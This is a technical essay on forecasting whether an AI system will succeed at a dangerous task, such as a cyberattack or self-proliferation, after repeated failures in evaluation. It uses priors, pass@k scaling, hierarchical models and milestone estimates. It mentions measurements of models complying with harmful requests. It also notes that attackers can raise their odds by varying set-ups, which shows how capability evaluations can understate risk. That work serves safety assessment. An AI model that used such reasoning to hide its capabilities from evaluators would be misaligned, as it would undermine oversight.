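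In practice, the sampler often can't draw every token, because many samplers discard unlikely tokens before drawing and computers round very small numbers to zero. If every successful output needs a discarded token, p is exactly zero under those settings. The task may also be impossible, perhaps because the software has no flaw to exploit or the model lacks a tool it would need. *Artificial Rosetta Stone* (2026), a paper on reconstructing Indian melodies with a sequence model, distinguishes transitions forbidden by the grammar from those merely missing from a finite sample, and warns against treating the second kind as impossible. The same caution applies to a record of 50 failures, which is also a finite sample.

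A success probability can be above zero and still be extremely small. If a task could be solved only by writing one particular sequence of 1,000 tokens, a system that picked each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would succeed with probability 10^-5000. A log-uniform prior with that floor would put the campaign success probability at 0.05%. In a campaign of 10,000 attempts, any p below 10^-8 gives at most a 0.01% chance of a success, so a point mass at zero is a convenient approximation for values far below 1/B.

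Putting that much weight so close to zero needs justification. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, think experts can sometimes justify a belief that a formally verified program with a simple function has no faults. They distinguish this from confidence that a complex program fails extremely rarely. For an AI system, the closest equivalent would be an argument that it can't do the task at all under the tested conditions, say because it has no network access. That argument no longer holds if a user gives it access. The fact that a model doesn't seem skilled enough is a weaker reason, and it supports a low p rather than p = 0.

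### The case for candour

Winkler and colleagues thought people relied too much on default priors and cautious bounds when analyzing records with no events. They return to the contrast agent given to 167 patients without a serious reaction, and first try the symmetric priors Beta(a, a), with a between 0 and 1. The 95% upper bound on the risk is 1.8% under the uniform prior (a = 1) and approaches zero as a shrinks. The range is wider for smaller samples, reaching up to 13.3% with 20 patients and 23.8% with 10. They conclude that an analysis can't count as objective when different schools' uninformative priors give such different results.

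All of these priors also put half their weight on risks above 50%. No radiologist would have believed that about a new contrast agent, so Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on what people do believe. They take the old agent's known risk, 0.15%, as the prior mean for the new one, and suppose that someone is 95% sure the new risk is below 0.75%, five times the old one. The beta distribution that fits both judgments is Beta(0.042, 27.96), equivalent to having seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients.

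After 167 patients without a reaction, the prior becomes Beta(0.042, 194.96). The chance that the next patient has a reaction is then 0.022%, and the 95% upper bound is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the bound from the rule of three. Varying the strength of the prior from 1 imaginary patient to 5,000, while keeping its mean at 0.15%, changes the bound substantially but never raises it above 0.4%.

Their second example involves co-author James Smith's newborn daughter, Casey. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000, and the test detects 99.9% of cases. The probability that Casey had it depended on the false-positive rate, but the programme had not yet produced a false positive.

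The most literal estimate of that rate is zero, which would make it certain that Casey was ill. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000, and with that bound Bayes' rule gives only a 1.7% chance of illness (the paper prints 1.8%). After talking to medical experts, the authors chose the prior Beta(1, 999). Updating it on the 13,000 negatives gave Beta(1, 13,999), with a mean of 1 in 14,000. The chance of illness was then 5.3%, about three times the figure from the "conservative" bound.

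The bound was meant to be cautious, but a high false-positive rate makes a positive result easier to dismiss, so in Casey's case the bound gave false reassurance. Winkler and colleagues therefore argue that analysts should be candid by using everything they know in the prior, reporting the whole posterior, and leaving caution to the person making the decision. The mean of the posterior was enough for a single baby, but they say that predicting the number of false positives in a large population requires the full distribution. Predicting the number of successes in a campaign of 10,000 attempts requires it too.

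Their informative prior has a weakness that matters for such campaigns. The two judgments concern the average risk and the top 5% of the range, and the beta formula determines everything below that. Because the tail exponent is only 0.042, half of the weight of Beta(0.042, 27.96) lies below 1.4 × 10^-9. The prior therefore implies a 50% chance that the new agent harms fewer than 1 patient in 700 million, a belief that nobody in the example expressed.

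A different prior, with a 95% chance that the risk is 0.118% and a 5% chance that it is 0.75%, can fit the same two judgments. Its mean is again 0.15%. After the 167 patients, the chance of a reaction in the next patient is 0.13%, six times the beta result. Among the next 10,000 patients, at least one reaction is practically certain under the two-value prior but has only a 15% chance under the beta prior. An honest judgment about the upper part of the range is therefore not enough when the answer depends on the lower part.

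### The case for worst-case priors

Engineers who assess safety-critical software do the same arithmetic, with software failure in place of AI success. They can avoid inventing details of the prior by using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor specifies only the part of the prior that the evidence can support, and the method reports the worst answer given by any prior that fits this partial description.

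Bishop and colleagues trace their interest in the problem to the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review found that a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be good enough for the plant as a whole, and the regulators accepted that instead. Some people involved seemed to reason that if they were fairly sure of the stronger claim, they could treat the weaker one as certain.

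Bishop and colleagues worked out when that reasoning holds. Suppose an expert is 1 − x confident that p is below y. The worst prior then puts probability 1 − x at p = y and probability x at p = 1, so the chance of failure on the next demand is x + y − xy. To treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure for that chance, the expert would need to be 99.91% sure that p is below 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues call this requirement too conservative to be useful.

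Testing changes this, because a single demand without a failure rules out p = 1. The worst prior still has two points, but the second moves to a smaller value of p, at which the tests could easily have produced no failures. An expert who is 99% sure that p is below 0.0005 can claim no better than a 1.05% chance of failure on the next demand before testing, and 0.057% after 50 demands without a failure.

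In the running example, suppose the evaluator is 99% sure that the AI system's success probability p is below one in a million and specifies nothing else about the prior. By the same method, 50 failures cut the worst-case chance of success from 1% to 0.0074% for the next attempt, but only from 1.99% to 1.95% for a campaign of 10,000 attempts. The worst prior for the campaign after those failures puts the remaining 1% of probability at a p of about 5 × 10^-4, where 50 failures are likely and a long campaign almost always succeeds. The campaign figure is essentially the evaluator's 1% doubt plus the 1% risk that remains if p is one in a million.

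Worst-case reasoning also shows how much the earlier point-mass result depended on the uniform half of the prior. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) fix a probability that the software has no faults and find that the worst way to spread the rest is to put it all at a single value. In the running example, with half of the weight on p = 0, that value is about 6 × 10^-4, and the campaign success probability is 49% instead of 1.9%. They call the conservatism of the uniform half "deceptive". A few good results eliminate the very high failure rates that made it look pessimistic before testing, which leaves nearly all the belief on zero.

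The worst-case method can require more or less testing than the classical one, depending on the assessor's prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles a self-driving car must cover without a fatality before an assessor can be 95% confident that it is as safe as a human driver. The classical method requires 275 million miles. The worst-case method requires 69 million if the assessor was already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human, and 476 million if the assessor was 10% confident of this.

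Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst-case probability that a run of future trials will pass without the feared event, which AI evaluators also want to know. They start from the uniform prior but keep only the weights it gives to three intervals of p, leaving the shape inside each interval open. To be 99% sure of no failure in the next 46 demands, an assessor needs 4,602 failure-free demands with the full uniform prior, but 46,861 with only the three weights. The tenfold difference comes from the uniform prior's exact shape, which few people would claim to have evidence for.

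### What each side can answer

The worst-case school's main objection to full priors is that people can't supply them. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that experts judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Software assessors see few products and rarely learn the true failure rate of the good ones. AI evaluators face a similar problem with dangerous tasks that no model has yet completed. Zhao and colleagues add that a prior chosen for mathematical convenience is dangerous when there may be no failures to correct it.

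The worst-case method needs expert judgment as well. In the example above, the evaluator had to supply the figures "99% sure" and "one in a million", which almost completely determined the answer for the campaign. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that experts are very poor at estimating the extreme tails of distributions. They also admit that their basic method is too conservative in one respect, since no amount of successful testing lets the expert claim anything better than the original value y. Adding some belief in p = 0 removes that limit, but then someone has to justify the extra belief.

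Casey's case poses a harder problem for anyone who wants a single cautious number, because a worst-case prior for one question is not the worst for another. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing a worst-case prior for a different question always errs towards optimism. In the running example, the worst prior for the next attempt puts the doubtful 1% near p = 0.02. Using it for the campaign gives a 1.4% chance of success, below the true worst case of 1.95%. Analysts can avoid this error by searching for a new worst-case prior for each question, if they know the question in advance. But other people may use a published worst-case figure in their own calculations, where nobody can be sure which direction is cautious.

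A worst case also can't replace an estimate when too much caution does harm too, for example by delaying a useful system. A decision-maker then has to weigh the probable outcomes, and a figure chosen for its pessimism distorts the comparison. Winkler and colleagues have the better argument here. But their approach depends on someone having real beliefs about the part of the range that matters, and their own example shows how easily people can take those beliefs from a formula without noticing.

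The two methods work better together. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that anyone with strong reasons for a particular prior should use it, then calculate the worst case to see how much the result depends on that prior. For the half-and-half prior in the running example, that means reporting 1.9% alongside 49%. A reader can then ask what evidence justifies the lower figure. More failures of the same kind would provide that evidence only slowly. Experience with other tasks, including those that models first failed and later solved, may be a better source.

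## Learning from how success rates vary across tasks

Evaluators rarely test an AI system on only one task. Suppose the evaluator in the running example has also given the system a hundred other tasks, and it solved some easily, some rarely and some never. The evaluator can use these results to estimate how the system's success probability p is distributed across tasks. In a method called empirical Bayes, the evaluator then uses that distribution as the prior for the dangerous task instead of picking a standard one.

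The evaluator treats each task's p as a random draw from a single distribution, finds the distribution that best explains all the results, and then updates it on the 50 failures like any other prior. The last step has a simple form. Let R(k) be the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts at each, which is 1 − pass@k. Among the tasks that are unsolved after n attempts, a fraction R(n + B)/R(n) will still be unsolved after B more. So for a task about which we know only that n attempts have failed,

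campaign success probability = 1 − R(n + B)/R(n).

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) analyses public records of 10,000 attempts per task, which make this easy to calculate. Meta's Llama-3-70B left 19.3% of a set of competition maths problems unsolved after 16 attempts at each, and 3.1% after 1,000. If it has failed at one of these problems 16 times, its chance of solving it within the next 984 attempts is 1 − 3.1/19.3, or 84%.

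An evaluator who stops at 50 attempts per task can measure R(50) but needs R(10,050). The answer depends on how the curve continues.

### Why the unsolved share falls slowly

For a single task with a fixed success rate p, the chance that it is still unsolved after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. If p is 0.001, the chance is 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000. The average of this chance over many tasks falls much more slowly. Several groups have found that it follows a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies it by the same factor.

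Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how the chance that every attempt fails can drop exponentially on each problem while its average across problems follows a power law. They found both patterns in records of Pythia, a family of open language models, attempting 128 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. The exponential drop is expected when every attempt is a fresh sample from the same prompt. They found the same patterns in attempts to get several companies' models to answer 159 harmful requests.

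The slow fall comes from the hardest tasks. After k attempts at each task, the model will have solved nearly all the tasks with p well above 1/k and almost none of those with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. If that share shrinks as a power of 1/k, so does the unsolved share, even though the chance that any given task remains unsolved falls exponentially with k.

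Schaeffer and colleagues prove this in both directions. Their results concern −log(pass@k), which is almost equal to the unsolved share once that share is small. In the first theorem, the density of tasks near p = 0 is C p^(a−1), for positive constants C and a, plus an error that vanishes faster as p approaches zero. Then for large k,

−log(pass@k) ≈ C Γ(a) k^(−a),

where Γ(a), the gamma function, is a constant once a is fixed. The second theorem is the converse. If −log(pass@k) approaches A k^(−a) for large k, then under mild regularity conditions the density near zero must approach (A/Γ(a)) p^(a−1). A power law in the average therefore appears exactly when the density near zero is a power of p, and the exponent of the curve is the tail exponent a.

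*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar et al., 2026) derives the unsolved share R(k) by integrating (1 − p)^k times the density of p. When k is large, only small values of p contribute, so we can replace (1 − p)^k with exp(−kp) and the density with C p^(a−1). Substituting z = kp brings a factor of k^(−a) outside the integral. The remaining integral of z^(a−1) exp(−z) from zero to infinity is Γ(a) by definition, so R(k) is approximately C Γ(a) k^(−a).

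On real benchmarks the tail exponent is usually below 1. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) fitted beta distributions to results on maths and coding problems and found exponents around 0.35. At that value, each tenfold increase in the number of attempts leaves 45% of the unsolved tasks still unsolved. If the dangerous task came from such a population, the approximation (n/(n + B))^a would give the 10,000-attempt campaign an 84% chance of success after 50 failures. Meir and colleagues point out that an exponent below 1 also makes the average number of attempts needed to solve a random task infinite, because the hardest tasks dominate the average.

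One model in the data on harmful requests, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow a power law. It complied with every request within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no tail of very hard requests, and the share of requests it hadn't yet complied with fell faster than any power law. The theorems predict this. They also imply that a power law describes a particular model on a particular set of tasks, and may not hold for a different set.

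Both theorems concern the limit as k goes to infinity and p goes to zero. With n attempts per task, an evaluator can trace the curve up to k = n, which gives information about the density down to roughly p = 1/n. To forecast a campaign 200 times longer, the evaluator must assume that the same power holds far below 1/n.

### Fitting the distribution

When all n attempts at a task fail, its measured success rate is zero, but its true success rate p could be anywhere between 0 and about 1/n. Schaeffer and colleagues choose a formula for the distribution of p across tasks, such as a beta distribution with an adjustable upper limit. They fit it so that the probability between 0 and 1/n matches the share of tasks with no successes, and results on the other tasks constrain the rest of the curve. The data determine only the total probability below 1/n, so how it is spread within that range depends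 on the chosen formula.

On synthetic data with a known exponent, the method's relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line to log(−log(pass@k)) against log k. Equivalently, it needed 100 to 10,000 times less compute for the same accuracy. But the synthetic data followed a power law by construction, so the test doesn't show how accurate the method is when the tail changes shape below 1/n.

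Kazdan and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, explain why the straight-line method does badly. It treats the estimates of pass@k at different values of k as separate data points, although they all come from the same attempts and, on a single task, one estimate usually determines the others. It also gives them equal weight, although some are much less precise than others. For a task with p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, their formulas give a standard error of 0.01 for pass@1 and 0.48 for pass@100. The method can even forecast success rates above 100%.

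Another flaw matters more for rare successes. Suppose the unsolved share is 0.99/k + 0.01/k^0.1. At k = 10, the first term is about 12 times the second, so a line fitted to early results will follow the first term. By k = 10,000, the first term has fallen to 0.0001 while the second is still 0.004, so the forecast of the unsolved share is about 40 times too low. A small group of very hard tasks has little effect on the results of a short test but makes up nearly all the tasks still unsolved after a long one.

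Kazdan and colleagues also found that the earlier method of Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorts tasks into bins by measured success rate, puts too much weight near zero. They replace it with a beta-binomial likelihood. If a task's p comes from Beta(a, b), the chance of s successes in n attempts is

(n choose s) × Be(a + s, b + n − s) / Be(a, b),

where Be is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta distribution's total weight equal 1. The fit uses the a and b that make the results on all tasks together most likely. A task with no successes needs no bin or special rule, because the formula gives the probability of n straight failures directly. The tasks can also have different numbers of attempts.

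The last feature lets them make more attempts at hard tasks. Their procedure always gives the next attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, and breaks ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts. For a simpler estimator, they show that the best allocation is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1). This is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 1 in 2,000 for a forecast of 1,000 attempts. Attempts at easy tasks add almost nothing to such a forecast.

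In one simulation, half the tasks had a 0.3 chance of success per attempt and the other half were impossible. When attempts were spread evenly, the fit didn't separate impossible tasks from hard ones, and it forecast too many successes. Extra attempts at the unsolved half quickly moved the forecast towards the correct 50%. The method helps less when most tasks are hard, because there are few easy tasks to take attempts from. This is likely to be true of a set of dangerous tasks.

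Kazdan and colleagues checked their forecasts against full records of 10,000 attempts per problem in maths, programming and getting past safety training. In one comparison, they fitted each method to 10,000 attempts across all problems, or about 50 to 100 per problem, and forecast pass@k for larger k. Their method's forecasts were closest to the full records across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

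They report exact errors for a synthetic test with 64 tasks and an average of only four attempts per task. In forecasts of pass@1000, the mean squared error was 0.030 for the binned method, 0.000017 for the beta-binomial fit, and 0.000006 with extra attempts at hard tasks. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 17, 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points. The test favoured the beta-binomial fit because the success probabilities came from a uniform distribution, which is a beta distribution. The test also had almost no very hard tasks, since 1,000 attempts solve 99.9% of tasks drawn from that distribution.

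A forecast that is accurate for the average task can be badly wrong about the hardest one, because real task sets can include a task unlike all the others. Singh and Singh found such a task among 127 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Llama-3-70B solved it 13 times in 10,000 attempts and solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. A beta distribution fitted to 64 attempts per problem matched the 126 easy problems and forecast that about 0.001% of problems would be unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The actual figure was about 0.2%, and even its lowest plausible value was more than 85 times the forecast. On the three other sets of results they examined, the fit forecast 6% to 43% too many unsolved tasks.

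The beta-binomial fit also needs some successes. If every attempt at every task fails, the likelihood is highest as *a* approaches zero, and the fitted distribution forecasts no success in a campaign of any length. The tail exponent for the unsolved tasks therefore has to come from the solved ones.

### Tasks within groups

A single beta distribution puts all tasks in one pool. Evaluation sets usually have more structure, with repeated attempts at each task and several tasks in each domain. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out how to combine the uncertainty from each level. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

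(variance of p between tasks)/M + (average of p(1 − p))/(MN).

More attempts per task shrink only the second term, so no number of attempts on the same tasks can show how the system would do on a new one. Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and get an average success rate of 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as if they came from 400 different tasks would give a standard error of only 2.5 points.

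They also warn that the usual formula for a standard error is misleading for tasks with no successes. The formula uses the observed success rate in place of p, so a task with 50 failures in 50 attempts gets an estimated rate of zero and a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that p is known to be exactly 0.

A hierarchical Bayesian model avoids this by estimating all the levels together. Each task has its own p, the tasks in a domain share a distribution, and the parameters of that distribution have a prior. A task with few attempts gets an estimate pulled towards those of similar tasks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a software framework of this kind, built at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had reason to make the most of small samples, since a single long task can cost hundreds of dollars to solve, according to its *HiBayES* announcement.

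The institute tried the framework on GAIA, a set of multi-step tasks for AI assistants. AI models tended to solve a task either nearly always or nearly never. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than a binomial one and could handle tasks that an AI model had never solved. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* later found that, of the methods it compared, hierarchical Bayesian models gave the most stable estimates on tasks for AI agents. Their estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a method that resampled whole groups of results.

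The main benefit of a hierarchical model for forecasting an unsolved task is that the forecast includes uncertainty about the tail exponent a. If the results were consistent with any a from 0.15 to 0.3, the campaign success probability in the running example would range from 55% to 80%. The model would average over that range instead of using only the best fit, but it would still assume that the tail has the chosen form.

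Average performance is a poor guide to that tail. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on simulated business tasks. The training raised the single-attempt success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points in every domain but hardly changed the share of tasks solved within 20 attempts. It had mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

### Forty unsolved tasks

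Suppose the system has solved 60 of 100 tasks at least once and has failed 50 times on each of the other 40. Those 40 tasks could all have p = 10^-4, or they could all have p = 10^-8.

All 2,000 attempts on the 40 unsolved tasks failed. The chance of this is (1 − 10^-4)^2000, or 0.82, in the first case and 0.99998 in the second. The results on the 60 solved tasks are equally likely in both cases, so the full results are 0.82 times as likely in the first case as in the second. An evaluator who began with even odds would lower the probability of the first case only from 50% to 45%.

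If the system makes 100,000 attempts at each of the 40 tasks, it will solve practically all of them in the first case. In the second case, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving each task, so it will most likely solve none.

A beta distribution gives an answer between these two. Setting b = 1 for simplicity, and choosing a so that 40% of tasks remain unsolved after 50 attempts, gives a tail exponent of about 0.21. Under the fitted distribution, another 100,000 attempts at each task would solve about 32 of the 40. The 2,000 failures don't support 32 over 40 or zero, because the 32 comes from extending a smooth curve from the solved tasks into the range where there are no successes.

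If all 40 tasks have the same success probability p, pooling their 2,000 failures lowers the 95% upper bound on p from 5.8%, the bound from 50 failures on one task, to 0.15%. If their success probabilities differ, the 0.15% bound applies only to their average. One task could have p = 5.8% and the other 39 could have p = 0, and the average would still be below 0.15%, so pooling does not lower the bound for any particular task.

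Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the evaluator tests 400 hard tasks 50 times each. If all of them have p = 10^-4, we expect the system to solve 2.0 of them. If 40 have p = 10^-3 and the other 360 are impossible, we expect it to solve 1.95. The evaluator couldn't tell from the results which case is true, but with 100,000 attempts per task, the system would solve all 400 tasks in the first case and only 40 in the second.

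Singh and Singh prove a general result of this kind. If every task gets n attempts, the numbers of successes determine only the averages of p, p^2 and so on up to p^n across the population. That is enough to calculate the unsolved share R(k) for any k up to n. For larger k there are different distributions of p that produce exactly the same pattern of successes and different values of R(k), even with infinitely many tasks. More tasks make the known averages more precise, but only more attempts per task reveal further ones. (There are exceptions for some special distributions, where the first n averages determine everything else.)

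In one of their examples, two distributions match on every result of a 64-attempt test, but the unsolved share falls as 1/(k + 1) under the first and eventually falls exponentially under the second. Another pair also has matching results but has tail exponents of 1 and 2. The theorems of Schaeffer and colleagues remain true, but an evaluator can't use them to determine the exponent from a fixed number of attempts without an assumption about the distribution's shape.

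How much this matters depends on the data. For Llama-3-70B on MATH, even if the results at 16 attempts per task were known exactly, the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%. With 64 attempts per task, the range narrows to between 3.08% and 3.19%. Both ranges assume perfect knowledge of how often each number of successes occurs, as if the benchmark had infinitely many tasks, and calculating the second took far more than the usual 16 digits of precision. A benchmark of 128 tasks cannot provide such knowledge. With 16 attempts at each of about 128 tasks, a deliberately cautious confidence interval typically ran from practically zero to 27.5%. The running example also requires a much longer extrapolation, from 50 attempts to 10,050.

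### Does the dangerous task belong with the others?

So far we have assumed that the dangerous task comes from the same population as the benchmark tasks. The choice of population can matter more than the fitting method. The table shows results for Llama-3-70B on three benchmarks, calculated from Singh and Singh's figures. The last column is the estimate an evaluator would give for an unsolved task from that benchmark.

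| Benchmark | Unsolved after 16 attempts | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Chance of success in the next 984 attempts after 16 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 19.3% | 3.1% | 84% |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73% |
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | 84% | 71% | 15% |

The same model with the same 16 failures gets an estimate of 84% or 15%, depending on which benchmark the task resembles. The GSM8K figure is based almost entirely on the single hard problem described earlier. In CodeContests, 87 of the 140 problems had no success in 10,000 attempts.

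A dangerous task could be harder than benchmark tasks because benchmark designers usually choose problems with known solutions so that they can check the answers, whereas nobody may know whether a hardened program has an exploitable flaw. The dangerous task could also be easier, because an attacker can often look for the weakest of many targets, while an evaluator tests only a few. Results on harmful requests are a doubtful guide as well, since a success there shows that the model stopped refusing, not that it can carry out a long and difficult attack.

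An evaluator can include this doubt in the calculation. Take the beta distribution from the previous example, with a tail exponent of 0.21. If the dangerous task belongs to that population, 50 failures had a 40% chance of occurring, and a further 10,000 attempts have a 67% chance of success. If it belongs to a much harder population, 50 failures were practically certain and so is the failure of the campaign. The results are:

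| Belief that the task belongs, before the test | Belief after 50 failures | Campaign success probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 53% |
| 50% | 29% | 19% |
| 10% | 4% | 3% |

The 50 failures are some evidence that the task doesn't belong to the population, since most tasks in the population would have produced a success by then. But the final answer still ranges from 3% to 53% depending on the starting belief, and repeating the benchmark doesn't refine that belief. Milletarì and Kundu make the general point that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution when they use extreme-value methods to forecast rare model behaviour. Their forecasts need measured probabilities above zero.

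Evaluators can test to some extent whether a forecast transfers to a new domain by leaving out one domain, fitting the distribution to the others and checking the forecast on the one they left out. This quickly shows how little evidence there is about differences between domains. The business benchmark that Milletarì and Kundu used has 507 tasks but only five domains. An evaluator can draw on about a hundred similar tasks to forecast a new task in one of those domains, but has only five examples of domains to draw on when the task is in a sixth. The original model's average success rates in the five domains ranged from 46% to 64%. Forecasting a catastrophic task is usually more like forecasting a task in a new domain.

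The tasks within a domain may also overlap. Llewellyn and Gray argue in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* that test prompts are often not independent. Grouping prompts by similarity inside a hierarchical model reduced the average error of their performance estimates by 4% to 73%. If the 40 unsolved tasks are variations on four underlying problems, they provide less information about the population than 40 unrelated tasks would.

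### When attempts share a cause

So far we have assumed that each task has one fixed p. For an AI agent working on a real system, p can also vary between attempts at the same task. It may depend on the wording of the prompt, the tools supplied, the version of the target, or a cause that the evaluator hasn't noticed. Buran and Čadek observe in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that the results of repeated evaluations often vary more than they would if attempts were independent and p were fixed, especially for agents. They found that a beta-binomial model with a parameter for this extra variation fitted markedly better on both a mathematics competition and a set of tool-using tasks.

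Suppose that 1 set-up in 10 gives the system a 30% chance of success on each attempt, and the other nine give it none. Over randomly chosen set-ups, the average success probability is 3%. The evaluator makes 50 attempts and all fail. How surprising this is depends on how the evaluator arranged them:

| Arrangement of the 50 attempts | Chance that all 50 fail | Equivalent number of independent attempts |
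|---|---|---|
| 50 set-ups, 1 attempt each | 22% | 50 |
| 5 set-ups, 10 attempts each | 60% | 17 |
| 1 set-up, 50 attempts | 90% | 3.5 |

The last column gives the number of independent attempts with p = 0.03 that would be equally likely to all fail. Fifty attempts with one set-up mostly test whether that set-up works, which is already clear after about ten failures.

Statisticians summarise this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between groups. For N attempts in one group, the effective sample size is

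N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Every attempt counts in full when ρ is 0, and all the attempts together count as one when ρ is 1. For values in between, N_eff can't exceed 1/ρ, however large N is. In the example above, ρ is about 0.28, and the formula gives an N_eff of 3.4 for 50 attempts with one set-up, close to the exact value of 3.5. The formula was designed for estimating averages, so it is only approximate when no attempt has succeeded. Kaur's correction for families of related prompts uses the same formula.

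Measured correlations can be very high. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) studied language models that judged the same item ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompting method, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten judgments were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 on a programming benchmark. At those values, 50 attempts at one task are worth fewer than two independent attempts for estimating performance on the whole benchmark.

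Those figures shouldn't be applied directly to the dangerous task, because they mostly reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the intraclass correlation this way and attributes the remaining variation to inconsistency on the same task. If the evaluator only wants to know how often the system solves one task under one fixed set-up, 50 fresh attempts count as 50 independent attempts. The discount applies when the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about set-ups or targets that the attempts did not cover. Calculating it requires the correlation between attempts that share a set-up. None of the developer documents Kaur examined reported this correlation.

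Results averaged over many tasks aren't enough to estimate this correlation. Levi shows that two different models fit the same pass@k curves. In one, tasks differ in difficulty and attempts are independent. In the other, all tasks are equally hard but each new attempt adds less than the one before, so that k attempts are worth 1 + 1/2^κ + 1/3^κ + … + 1/k^κ independent ones, for some constant κ. If κ is 0.5, the evaluator's 50 attempts are worth about 13 independent ones.

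By the same formula, the attackers' 10,000 attempts count as only about 200 independent attempts, so shared causes weaken the campaign as well as the test. The attackers can avoid this by varying the set-up. In the example where one set-up in ten is good, a campaign that makes all 10,000 attempts with one randomly chosen set-up has a 10% chance of success. A campaign that makes 50 attempts with each of 200 set-ups is almost certain to succeed. In either case, an evaluator who made 50 attempts with one randomly chosen set-up would have had a 90% chance of seeing all 50 fail.

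## Estimating a whole task from its steps

So far we have counted each attempt only as a success or a failure. But two failed attacks on a company network can be very different. One agent may never get in, while another reaches the last machine and runs out of time. If an evaluator can measure how often the agent passes each step, we can multiply those rates to estimate the success probability p of the whole task, even if no attempt has ever completed it. (The average number of steps completed, a common score for simulated attacks, measures progress but doesn't give this probability.)

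### The milestone method

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such a method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The evaluator divides the task into milestones, which are intermediate steps that the agent has to pass in a fixed order. To test a milestone, the evaluator puts the agent in a prepared state where all the earlier milestones are complete, and runs it several times from there. With k milestones, the estimate is

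p = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_k,

where p_1 is the success rate at the first milestone and each later p_i is the rate at milestone i once the agent has passed the ones before it. This is the chain rule of probability, and it doesn't require the steps to be independent. It does require the evaluator to measure each rate from the states that the agent would really reach.

Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent passes each with probability 0.1, so p is 10^-4. If the evaluator makes 100 attempts at the whole task, there is a 99% chance that all fail, and only about 1 attempt in 1,000 gets as far as trying the fourth milestone. If the evaluator instead makes 100 attempts at each milestone, they can expect about ten successes per milestone. The product of the four observed success rates then has a standard error of about 64% of the true value of p. Matching that precision with whole-task attempts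 would take about 24,000 runs.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, prove that the product never has a higher variance than the direct estimate, if the evaluator attempts each milestone as many times as they would have attempted the whole task. But the gain depends on how the difficulty is spread across the milestones. If three of the four milestones are easy and the agent passes the remaining one once in 10,000 attempts, the evaluator needs about as many attempts at that milestone as at the whole task. Finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software may be such a milestone.

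### Forty failures

Phuong and colleagues applied the method to self-proliferation, an AI system's ability to do things such as set up its own infrastructure or acquire resources. One task, "Implement paper", had four milestones. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues gave each milestone's success rate a uniform prior and reported a 97.5% posterior probability that a complete trial succeeds less than 1 time in 2,700.

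The result shows how much using the product changes the conclusions a record of failures seems to support. It is otherwise only of historical interest, because both models are long out of date. The table compares 97.5% upper limits on p from forty failures.

| Forty failures | Upper limit on p |
|---|---|
| At the whole task | 8.8% |
| Ten at each milestone, multiplying four separate bounds | 0.9% |
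| Ten at each milestone, with uniform priors | 0.037% |
| Ten at each milestone, with one joint confidence bound | 0.006% |

Multiplying separate bounds is too pessimistic because it assumes bad luck at all four milestones, which has about a 1 in 2.6 million chance of happening. The joint bound is instead calculated from every set of four success rates that had at least a 2.5% chance of producing all forty failures. The product of the four rates is largest when each is 8.8%, so the bound is 0.088^4, or about 0.006%.

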